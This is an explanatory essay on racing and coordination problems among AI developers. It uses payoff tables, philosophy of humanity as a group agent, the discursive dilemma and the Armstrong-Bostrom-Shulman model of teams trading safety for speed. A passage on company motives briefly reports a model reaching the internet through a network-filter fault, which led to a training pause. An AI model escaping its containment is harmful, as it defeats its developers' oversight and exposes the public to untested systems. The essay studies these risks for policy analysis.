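# Races and coordination problems among competing actors in AI deployment

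## The actors, their interests and the outcomes they produce together

Deployment here means putting an AI system to use, whether a company releases it to customers or a firm or government runs it internally. It depends on separate decisions by many parties. Companies train the models, investors fund the training, governments permit, buy or restrict the results, and employers decide which tasks to hand over. A race or coordination problem arises when such decisions, each reasonable for the party making it, together produce a result that most of the parties would have rejected. Economists and strategists recognized this pattern in price wars, pollution and military spending long before AI. Most analysis of the pattern in AI borrows their main tool, game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

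The problem became public in 2026, when the heads of competing AI companies asked for limits on their own work. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed principles for a federal law, including a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first such appeal, there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

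### Who takes part

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide how fast to train, how much to test and when to release, and the other actors depend on those decisions. Their executives want revenue and a technical lead, and many of them say they also want to avoid a disaster. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mostly treats companies as if they were motivated only by profit. The paper does not claim that this is true, but uses it as a worst case because a company's other motives will rarely make it less careful. Commercial aims do conflict with safety. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them reached the internet through a fault in the network filters. It resumed training 11 days later and has since conceded that the pause made it less competitive,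 according to *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), a Spanish-language opinion column in Infobae.

Investors control the money and want a return on it. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). On 4 December, hours after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year, shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which sell computing power to OpenAI, fell by 9.4% and 12%. Infobae puts four of OpenAI's computing contracts at some $710 billion in total, or about 14 times its reported annual revenue, payable over several years. OpenAI has not confirmed the revenue figure, but a company with obligations anywhere near that size will find a lost quarter expensive.

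Staff control the work, and they do not always want what their employer wants. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for limiting the pace of development, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), which cited Axios. In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

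States want security, growth and a position at least level with their rivals. They alone can bind every company on their territory, though they may not care to. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. 정 (2026), in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들*, reports another of his replies: companies that think superintelligence dangerous can agree among themselves not to build it. (What kind of game states play against one another depends on payoffs of their own.)

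Customers are an obstacle to that suggestion. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed on a slowdown that would hold back the products the subscribers pay for. Firms that adopt AI are customers too. They want cheaper or better output than their competitors, and they decide which tasks to give to machines. They are poorly placed to judge what they buy. Askell and colleagues compare them to consumers of aviation software, who cannot check its safety for themselves.

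Workers want jobs, pay and some say over how they work. They control their own labour but usually have little influence over whether an employer automates. The last group is members of the public who never chose to take part, such as a defendant whom a court scores with a risk-assessment tool. They can vote and sue, but both work slowly. The group also includes people not yet born, who can neither sue a developer nor stop buying from it.

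### Externality, race, equilibrium, coordination failure

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who chose it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. The buyers were at risk, and so were pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the sale. Companies lose money when buyers stay away but face no comparable loss when strangers are harmed, so they tend to spend too little on protecting strangers.

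A race is a contest in which being earlier than a rival is itself worth something, so each actor is under pressure to move faster than it otherwise would. A race does not need a fixed end point. Two developers that only want to stay ahead of each other are racing if there is a first-mover advantage, meaning that releasing first brings a lasting gain such as market share or user data. That advantage may not exist, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Some economists think that late entrants often do better.

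An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing its own choice alone. It can still be unpleasant for everyone. If every shop on a street opens on Sundays, a shop that closes loses customers, so all stay open, even those whose owners would happily agree on a shared day off.

The shopkeepers face a coordination failure, an outcome that every actor involved likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. Whether an outcome is a coordination failure depends on which actors are counted. A price war is one for the sellers, but it benefits their customers, which is why competition law forbids sellers to end it by agreement. Pollution can be bad for both the polluting firms and everyone else. Askell and colleagues put a race to the bottom on AI safety in the same category as pollution if it leaves systems less safe than both the public and the companies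 would like.

### Two firms that can wait or release

Suppose two firms, A and B, have each built a system that works but needs three more months of safety testing. Each must decide whether to wait or release now, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for a firm, counting everything that matters to it, including its own losses from an accident. A's payoff comes first.

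| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both companies wait, they split the market and sell sound products. If only one waits, the other takes most of the customers. If neither waits, they split the market again but sell faulty products.

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. Releasing is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited. This outcome is an equilibrium because a firm that switched to waiting on its own would drop from 2 to 1, and it is the only one because releasing is always the better choice.

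This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first known experiment on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better to confess whatever the other does. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the defining order of payoffs for each player, from best to worst: being the only one to act selfishly, mutual restraint, mutual selfishness, and being the only one to show restraint. Only the order of the payoffs matters (here 4, 3, 2, 1), and neither firm needs to know anything about the other's payoffs.

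Trusting B to wait does not make waiting the better choice for A. If A assigns probability *p* to B's waiting, then waiting is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and releasing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Releasing is therefore worth 1 more at every value of *p*, even when A is certain that B will wait.

If customers distrust a hurried product when a tested one is on its way, a lone releaser's payoff could fall from 4 to 2.5, with the other payoffs unchanged.

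| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A releases** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A now prefers to wait too (3 against 2.5). If B releases, A still prefers to release (2 against 1). So there are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both release, and both firms prefer the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's passage about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, separated the two cases while working on how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, states Sen's distinction for any number of players. In the first case restraint is never in an individual's interest, and in the second, the assurance game, it is only if everyone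 else shows restraint too.

A firm's confidence that its rival will wait now matters. Waiting is still worth 1 + 2*p*, but releasing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*. Waiting is better when 1 + 2*p* > 2 + 0.5*p*, which gives *p* > 2/3. The threshold is above one half because a firm that waits when its rival releases gives up 1, while a firm that releases when its rival waits gives up only 0.5.

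A firm that cannot predict whether its rival will wait or release, and so treats the two as equally likely, expects a payoff of 2 from waiting and 2.25 from releasing. It therefore releases, as does a rival with the same uncertainty. Both firms would also release early in a prisoner's dilemma, so an observer cannot tell from this behavior which game they are in.

### Why the difference matters

In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs to get both firms to wait. If a regulator takes 1.5 from any firm that releases early, the 4 in the first table falls to 2.5 and the 2 falls to 0.5, so waiting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If the penalty applies only to a firm that releases while the other waits, as under a pact that lapses once both sides have broken it, the 4 still falls to 2.5 but the 2 doesn't change, which gives the second table. Mutual waiting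 is then stable but not certain, because each firm still needs to believe that the other will wait.

In the assurance game, the firms may fail to wait only because each doubts that the other will. If A visibly waits first, B gets 3 by waiting and 2.5 by not waiting, so B waits too. A can foresee this, so it loses nothing by going first. In the prisoner's dilemma, B responds to the same move by not waiting, which gives B 4 and A 1. The value of an announced delay, such as Anthropic's decision to postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, therefore depends on which game better matches the firms' situation and on whether rivals can check that the delay is real.

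Which game developers are in depends on whether one that was confident its rivals were holding back would still rather release, and companies' public statements are weak evidence on that. Press accounts tend to assume the worse case. 凤凰网, following Axios, describes a classic prisoner's dilemma because any company or country that slows down alone risks falling behind, but a firm that waits alone does badly in both tables. Calls for legislation also fit both games. Amodei says that only law can ensure that everyone complies, and a firm in either game would welcome a law that raised both firms' payoffs from 2 to 3.

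Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt may depend on the activity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, though it does not measure any developer's payoffs. The classification seems plausible, since a lone company with a much stronger model stands to gain far more than a lone company that skips a safety test. Askell and colleagues point out that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. When it is unclear which game applies, a rule designed for the prisoner's dilemma would therefore work in either, though it would require heavier enforcement than a stag hunt needs.

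### What such tables leave out

The tables show two actors, but AI deployment involves more. Suppose that five firms face the second table's payoffs and that a single early release is enough to leave the firms that wait worse off. To hold back, each firm then needs to be two-thirds confident that all four of its rivals will do the same. If it judges the four independently, it must be a little over 90% confident in each one. Adding firms therefore makes restraint much harder even when no firm's preferences change.

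The firms also move only once, whereas real developers compete again with every model. One that jumps ahead this spring may face retaliation in the autumn. Askell and colleagues think this makes one-move examples err towards pessimism. Developers can also adjust their speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can do so at any moment, and find that the risk of disaster determines whether only racing, only restraint or either can be an equilibrium.

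The weakest assumption is that everyone knows the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each firm earns 2 a round if both cut corners and 1 if both are careful. Two reckless firms therefore do better than two careful ones in any single round, and the dilemma appears only over the whole race, as the risk of losing everything builds up. Two careful firms end with 59 each, and two reckless ones with 68 multiplied by their chance of survival, so recklessness is the worse joint outcome once the chance of ruin passes about 13%. Nobody knows that chance for real AI systems, and the size of the commercial prize is uncertain too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly assume that the winner takes all, and leaves open whether users' trust and willingness to adopt would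 slow a risky race or speed it up.

Firms can also misread each other, because caution comes in degrees, an agreement may be vague about what counts as breaking it, and a company can neglect safety without deciding to.

Finally, both tables show payoffs only for the two firms. If every early release reduced bystanders' payoffs by 5, the equilibria would not change, because neither firm bears that loss. The firms also leave out benefits to others. If patients would gain from having a diagnostic system three months sooner, beyond what they or their hospitals pay for it, neither firm counts that extra gain, and two firms that successfully coordinate on waiting may leave those patients worse off.

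## Whether humanity can be treated as a single decision-maker

Two firms that agree to wait can still leave patients worse off, so what is best for the firms together is not necessarily best for everybody. Many writers on AI say that humanity should decide how fast to build, or whether to build at all. This can mean several things. It can be a moral standard that judges a choice by its effects on everyone, including people not yet born. It can be a prediction that people will act together once the danger is plain. It can also be a claim to speak for everyone, as when an executive announces what "we" want from AI. An argument for the moral standard does not support the prediction, and neither gives anyone the authority to speak for humanity.

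### The perspective of humanity

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, gave the idea of humanity as a single decision-maker its best-known form in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The book is about existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future through extinction or unrecoverable collapse. In a 2019 talk about the book, Ord estimated the chance of such a catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, mostly because of engineered pandemics, AI and unforeseen dangers. He said that ethicists usually ask what one person should do, sometimes what a nation should do, and lately what everyone alive should do. He proposed also asking what humanity should do, counting every generation.

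In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020), Ord argues that nuclear weapons made this perspective necessary. They allowed one generation, for the first time, to destroy everything earlier ones had built and everything later ones might achieve. Most of the people with something at stake are not around to object. He counts about a hundred billion who came before, nearly eight billion alive, and an unknown number still to come. He gives five reasons to care about this risk, and a reader can reject one and still accept the conclusion. The reasons are the harm to people alive, the loss of the future, what we owe the past, the imprudence of running such a risk, and the possibility that intelligent life exists nowhere else.

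Ord also compares humanity to one person. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is some 200,000 years old, so he sees it as an adolescent, with growing strength and poor judgment. *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (Ord, 2020) equates a four-year election cycle with about four hours of a human life, so a politician who thinks three elections ahead is planning for the next half a day. Ord calls humanity's patience, prudence and wisdom civilizational virtues, and their absence civilizational vices.

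One objection to the comparison is that humanity is not a person and makes no decisions. Ord concedes much of this in the 2020 article, writing that humanity is "not a coherent agent" because people disagree deeply, compete constantly and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he adds that the same is "true of all collective agents", and that people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

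I think this answer works for interests. A company whose managers quarrel still has an interest in staying solvent, even if the quarrel prevents them from serving it. Similarly, people can share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe without being able to act on it. Whether the answer also works for decisions is a separate question, because a company can usually end a quarrel and issue an instruction.

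Someone who looks at both firms in the previous section's example together can ask which outcome has the largest total payoff. Unlike the earlier analysis, this requires the payoffs to be on one scale, which we assume here. The table shows the totals for the original prisoner's dilemma, and then the totals with bystanders included, who lose 5 from each early release in one version and gain 2 from each in another.

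| | Firms only | Bystanders lose 5 per early release | Bystanders gain 2 per early release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both wait** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **One releases** | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| **Both release** | 4 | −6 | 8 |

The firms release early in all three columns, as before. Judged by the total, waiting is best in the first two columns and releasing is best in the last, so treating humanity as a single decision-maker does not always favor caution. It also doesn't show which column describes a real AI system. That depends on how likely an accident is and how much people would gain from having the system sooner, and both are open questions.

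### Who counts as humanity

The totals also depend on whom one includes, which is unsettled. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, begins with the dictionary meaning, all living human beings, and tests it on imagined cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can survive but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, for instance under a permanent tyranny. Human beings still exist in all three, yet she expects that people who worry about extinction would find little comfort in that.

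Perhaps humanity consists of what people can do and enjoy, such as reasoning, culture, science and flourishing. That definition handles the three cases, but it might one day apply to machines too. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who works on existential risk, defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species. Ord says his use of the word should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Finneron-Burns wants a definition that combines human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing.

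| Does humanity survive if ... | only two people are left | people lose their reason | every life is wretched | machines replace people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All living human beings** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Abilities and flourishing, in any body** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing** | No | No | No | No |

The last column matters most for AI. Two developers could both promise to protect humanity and be committed to opposite things, if one believes that intelligent machines would carry humanity on and the other believes they would end it. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial beings would live much better lives than we do, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. Her main objection, which she takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that it matters to us which species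 does science and makes art, even if it doesn't matter to the universe. That will not persuade someone who thinks loyalty to one's species is a prejudice, and I doubt any definition of "humanity" can settle the dispute, since each side has built its values into the word.

Finneron-Burns also points out that what is good for humanity can be bad for the people in it. Drastic cuts in consumption might lengthen humanity's future by limiting climate change, but they would harm those who have to live with less. She is not sure how to weigh the two. Delaying the release of a medical AI system raises the same problem if the delay lowers the risk of a later disaster but deprives some patients of treatment now. Anyone who defends the delay as good for humanity still has to justify it to those patients.

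### Whether a civilization can have a character

Anders Sandberg (2025), of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, takes Ord's talk of virtues more literally than most readers would. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, he asks whether humanity's virtues could be real traits. He quotes a passage of *The Precipice* in which Ord goes further than he did in the article and treats humanity as a group agent made up of all people over all time. (A group agent is a body organized so that it can hold aims and act on them as one.) In the same passage, Ord allows that the virtues might only be a useful way of diagnosing weaknesses.

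Sandberg defines a civilizational virtue as an acquired trait of a civilization that produces good outcomes or is good in itself. A group might be patient simply because most of its members are, but he is more interested in traits that come from how a group works, which its members may lack. For example, individual scientists are often biased, yet the scientific community slowly removes errors through the way it tests and replaces theories.

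His evidence that civilizations have characters is historical. The Vikings colonized opportunistically, by wintering somewhere and then settling. Greek cities planned their colonies deliberately, and the Chinese empire grew mainly by absorbing and governing its neighbors. If societies have approached similar tasks so differently, today's global civilization plausibly has a character too, and could have had a different one.

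This supports the claim that large groups behave in lasting patterns. It is weaker support for the claim that they have virtues or vices, which normally involve acting for a reason. Sandberg discusses markets, where sellers who pursue their own gain may make a country prosperous without any of them aiming at it. Such a market is virtuous on an account based only on behavior, but not on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account of group virtue, which requires the members to commit themselves to a good end.

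An AI race has the same structure with a worse result. Calling two firms in a prisoner's dilemma reckless fairly describes the outcome but is misleading about its cause, because urging them to be more patient would not change their payoffs.

Sandberg also answers the objection that humanity's course is fixed whatever anyone intends. Gas molecules move in complicated ways, yet pressure and temperature follow simple laws, and perhaps history also follows simple laws despite the complexity of individual actions. If so, it would be pointless to say that humanity should choose anything. He replies, following Karl Popper, that new ideas change history and that nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. Small events can also have very large effects. The 1944 Bretton Woods meeting set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and made the dollar the world's reserve currency, and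 its outcome depended a lot on who attended and on chance.

I find the Bretton Woods example convincing against the claim that the future is fixed. But delegates made the choices there. The example shows that some people can redirect the world economy, which could be true even if most people have no say in it, so it does little to show that humanity chooses.

Sandberg grants that humanity has little autonomy now, because the world's states answer to no common authority, but says that it may be slowly gaining some. He mentions partial successes such as the International Court of Justice, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He also thinks that AI might eventually help people coordinate well enough for humanity to become an autonomous agent, though he more or less acknowledges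 that this is speculation.

### What a group needs before it can decide

How far humanity is from being an agent depends on what counts as an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the most influential account of group agency, in which a group mainly needs a way to form joint judgments and members who act on those judgments even when they disagree.

Most collections of people meet neither condition. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) lists the pedestrians on a street, people with even telephone numbers, and first-born children as groups in name only, and contrasts them with groups that have a purpose, such as juries, trusts, museums and states. *Collective Wisdom*, which applies the same theory, describes a central bank's monetary policy committee as a plausible candidate for at least a rudimentary agent, and a random crowd in a town center as a group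 that is not an agent. The committee can issue a joint statement through a procedure such as a vote or an agreed way of deliberating.

A company meets both requirements fairly well. When OpenAI's managers decided in September to stop training its most capable models, they had the authority to do so, and the staff complied. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly disagree with their employers about which models are safe, but they carry out the decisions or leave. States meet the requirements less well. They have legislatures, courts and police, but a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits, and citizens evade laws they dislike.

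Humanity has some of the institutions it would need to make decisions as a group. In the United Nations General Assembly, each government votes on behalf of its country, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. Most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. Treaties bind only the states that join them, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Most members of Ord's group agent could not take part in any procedure, because they are dead or unborn. Going by his figures, only about 7% of the people born so far are alive.

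Arias Maldonado (2019), in *Humanity as a political subject in the Anthropocene*, reaches a similar conclusion about environmental dangers. (The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the whole planet.) He finds no collective subject that could deal with them and no global government able to pass laws. He adds that national democracies increasingly have too many actors who can block a decision. In his account, global action comes after a psychological step in which people come to see humanity as an agent that can respond to such dangers. Ord's lens might help with that step, but it would not supply the procedure.

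Ord's comparison of humanity with companies fails here. All collective agents contain disagreement, as he says, but a company has a way of settling it that its members accept in advance, and humanity has one only on the few subjects that a widely ratified treaty covers. His remark in the 2019 talk that humanity's future is almost entirely within humanity's control needs the same qualification. It is true in that the largest risks come from what people do, while he puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 per century. But the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma also control their outcome completely and still end up with the worse one, so a harmful process can continue even when people cause all of it, if nobody directs it.

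Predictions that humanity will pull back are only as good as the case that particular governments or companies will do so. *The Precipice* makes no such prediction. Ord writes that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight it needs, and he leaves open whether it will find them in time.

### When majorities contradict one another

Even if humanity had a procedure for making collective decisions, it would face what Pettit calls the discursive dilemma, a problem for every group that tries to decide on the basis of reasons. Suppose three parties, X, Y and Z, are considering whether to delay an AI system. They agree that they should wait if, and only if, the system is dangerous and waiting would make it safer. X accepts both points. Y thinks the system is dangerous but doubts that more months of testing would find the faults. Z thinks testing would improve the system but that it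 is already safe enough. A majority accepts each point, but only X accepts both, so the group would delay if it voted on each point separately and would not if it voted directly on the delay.

| | Is the system dangerous? | Would waiting make it safer? | Should we wait? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **X** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Y** | Yes | No | No |
| **Z** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

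Each of the three parties has consistent views, but the positions that win a majority are inconsistent with one another. By two votes to one, the parties hold that the system is dangerous, that waiting would make it safer, and that they should not wait.

If the parties vote only on whether to wait, the group releases the system even though its stated reasons support waiting. If a chairperson instead takes a vote on each reason and derives the decision from the results, the group waits, against the wishes of two of the three members. Pettit notes that the group could also keep the vote against waiting and give up one of the reasons. It would then have to declare, for example, that the system is not dangerous, although two of its three members think it is.

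In his own, harsher example, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them rejects a different point, so each point has the support of two of them, but all three oppose giving up the raise. If they vote on each point separately, they will commit themselves to a sacrifice that none of them wants.

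The dilemma is not rare. If each of X, Y and Z is equally likely to hold any of the four possible pairs of views, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Six of them, or a little over 9%, produce the dilemma by matching the pattern in the table with the parties in any order. In a very large group the figure approaches 25%, because each reason wins a majority about half the time and both win about a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the members favor waiting. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, so these figures show only that the dilemma can arise without a contrived vote.

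List and Pettit prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no systematic method can always produce complete and consistent joint views while accepting any consistent set of individual views, giving every member equal weight and treating every question by the same rule. Each way around this result gives up one of these conditions. A dictator's views are consistent, but the other members have no weight. Voting only on the reasons and deriving the conclusion from them works because it treats the conclusion differently from the reasons. Requiring unanimity avoids contradictions, but Pettit points out that the group would then fail to reach a view on many pressing questions.

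The problem also arises over time, even for groups that never discuss their reasons together. Governments might agree at one summit that the most capable systems are dangerous, agree at a later one that longer testing makes systems safer, and consider compulsory delays at a third. A fresh vote may contradict their earlier judgments, but following those judgments may impose a delay that most of the governments oppose. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose must eventually deal with this, and that many do so by holding themselves to their earlier judgments. He sees that discipline as the reason for calling them agents with minds of their own.

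Ord is partly right, because courts, companies and cabinets face the same dilemma and can still make decisions once they have settled which procedure to follow. The dilemma also makes statements about what humanity thinks less informative than they sound. Even if surveys showed that most people consider advanced AI dangerous, and that most think slower development would make it safer, it would not follow that most people want development to slow down. Researchers would have to ask them that directly. In a case like the one in the table, whoever chose between asking about the reasons and asking about the conclusion could determine the result.

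### Who "we" are

Brian Boyd's essay *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024) asks who the "we" is when people say that we need ethics for AI. OpenAI's charter declares that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Google lists being accountable to people among its principles. Boyd thinks very large companies need to present their products as being for everyone because their influence and profits would otherwise be hard to justify. The word "fiduciary" is odd here because the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue the trustee, while humanity has no way to sue OpenAI.

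Boyd considers an experiment by the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, to be the most serious attempt at a universal "we". In the experiment, which OpenAI helped fund, a chatbot asked roughly 500 volunteers how ChatGPT should respond to hard moral questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot kept asking why until it reached a value that the volunteer recognized as basic, and wrote it on a "card". Other participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined the votes into a map of values. 89% of participants agreed that the map stated their preferred value fairly, even when others had judged a different value wiser.

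That is a good result for a first trial. But Boyd objects, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, that power lies with those who determine which alternatives people may choose between. He describes a conversation in which a parent tells the resulting chatbot that a child hates taking his medication for school. The chatbot suggests talking to the doctor and asking the child what a good day would look like. Boyd doubts that OpenAI would ever let it recommend taking the child out of the school, advice he might give another father. His objection can be taken further, because asking the volunteers how ChatGPT should answer assumes that it will be available in the first place.

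The same complaint was made earlier in environmental politics. Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, object to describing the Anthropocene as the work of the human species. That view traces climate change to traits humans evolved, such as the ability to handle fire. They reply that humankind in general neither created the fossil-fuel economy nor keeps it going, and that blaming the species is both bad analysis and an obstacle to action. *Delusions about the human in the Anthropocene* (2024) argues that this view blames humanity even though the steam engine points to the industrialization of Europe.

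"Humanity is racing to build superintelligence" has the same fault. A few companies are racing, with money from investors and permission from governments. The sentence hides who decides, who gains and who is exposed. The shareholders who bought into Anthropic in November stand to profit if its models sell. A defendant whom a court scores with a risk-assessment tool is harmed by its errors and had no part in choosing it. Appeals for restraint, including companies' calls for shared limits, can blur the same distinctions. The four subscribers who sued over an alleged slowdown had not authorized anyone to hold products back on their behalf.

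Boyd wants smaller groups to decide, such as a religious community or a group of parents, because they share enough to say "we" honestly. His model is the Amish, whose communities weigh each new technology against their way of life before accepting it. The novelist Neal Stephenson coined "Amistics" for such choices. Boyd does not think the excluded would solve the problem by claiming the word "we" for themselves. A movement that speaks for the marginalized and wins the power to enforce its decisions becomes open to the same accusation, and the dispute continues.

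Letting each community decide for itself seems right for many uses of AI. A school can decide whether its pupils may use a chatbot without consulting the rest of the world. This approach fails when the harm reaches people outside the community, as with the pedestrian whom a Volkswagen with faulty brakes might have hit. The Amish can refuse a product and still be harmed by someone else's accident with it. Boyd seems to see this, because he calls for a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons or, short of that, limits that the major powers could accept, and no local community can arrange either. He also admits that no coherent "we" exists to make some decisions, such as how ChatGPT should reason about values.

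### What the lens can still show

Ord can reply that the critics have misread his purpose. He asks what people could accomplish if they acted together and what responsibilities they share, without denying that they differ and conflict. His example is smallpox. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate it during the Cold War. The work required governments, vaccinators and money, but no agent called humanity. Still, to see that the campaign was worth it, someone had to compare a world where every country took part with one where each protected only its own people.

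The critics also need a comparison like this. They can't object that a company gains at the expense of people who had no say without counting those people, and Malm and Hornborg's complaint about inequality presupposes that everyone's share matters. Boyd similarly says that claims on behalf of the oppressed are parasitic on the universal "we" that they attack. So the political critique does not refute the lens, but it does show how the lens can be misused. Adding up everyone's gains and losses hides who gains and who loses, and a total of 8 in the earlier table could include someone who loses everything.

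The claim that humanity should slow down is defensible if the speaker means that people would be better off in total, and specifies which people are counted and who would lose out. To claim that humanity will slow down, a speaker would have to name the governments and companies that would do so and give some reason to expect that they will. The claim that humanity wants to slow down would require a vote that nobody has held, and even a vote could not provide a mandate from people not yet born. A company may still argue that its plans serve everyone's interests, and others can check that argument, but the company can't settle the matter by saying that it acts on everyone's behalf.

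## How competition moves effort from safety to speed

Even a company that sincerely wants to serve everyone must divide its staff, computing power and time between making its systems stronger and making them safer. Several researchers have modeled how rivals make this choice, and others have had people, and later language models, play a simplified version of it. In the researchers' models, competition usually pushes effort towards speed. The models differ on how far, and on whether rivals become more or less careful when they learn more about each other.

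### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and later work on AI races often cites it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. If it chose 0.7, its AI works with probability 70% and causes a disaster with probability 30%.

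A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company can have a high e without hating its rivals, for example because it would go bankrupt if a competitor built a working AI first.

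The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that seldom changes who wins. If they range only from 0 to 0.5, a team that drops every precaution always beats a fully careful rival.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or any other team is. All the teams then face the same choice and settle on the same safety level, s. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, whatever the number of rivals. A win is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth se. The gain from the cut is therefore εse/µ. The loss comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n when there are n teams. In those cases its system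 is now more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes every precaution.

Adding teams reduces safety because a team's own carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins. Each team wins half the time when there are two teams and a tenth of the time when there are ten, but the gain from cutting precautions stays the same. With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams take every precaution, three accept a 33% chance of disaster, and five accept 60%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance for five teams to 20%.

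Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between groups, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They are less hopeful about changing µ, which depends mostly on the technology, though researchers could concentrate on approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In this model, teams that know how capable they are take more risks on average than teams that don't. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and A has a capability of 1.8 while B has 1.5. If neither knows either team's capability, both take every precaution, A wins and its system works.

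If each team knows its own capability but not the other's, each sets its safety level at half its capability. A, with a capability of 1.8, chooses 90% and still wins. A weak team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 20%, because it will probably lose unless it takes more risk. The danger therefore comes from races between two weak teams.

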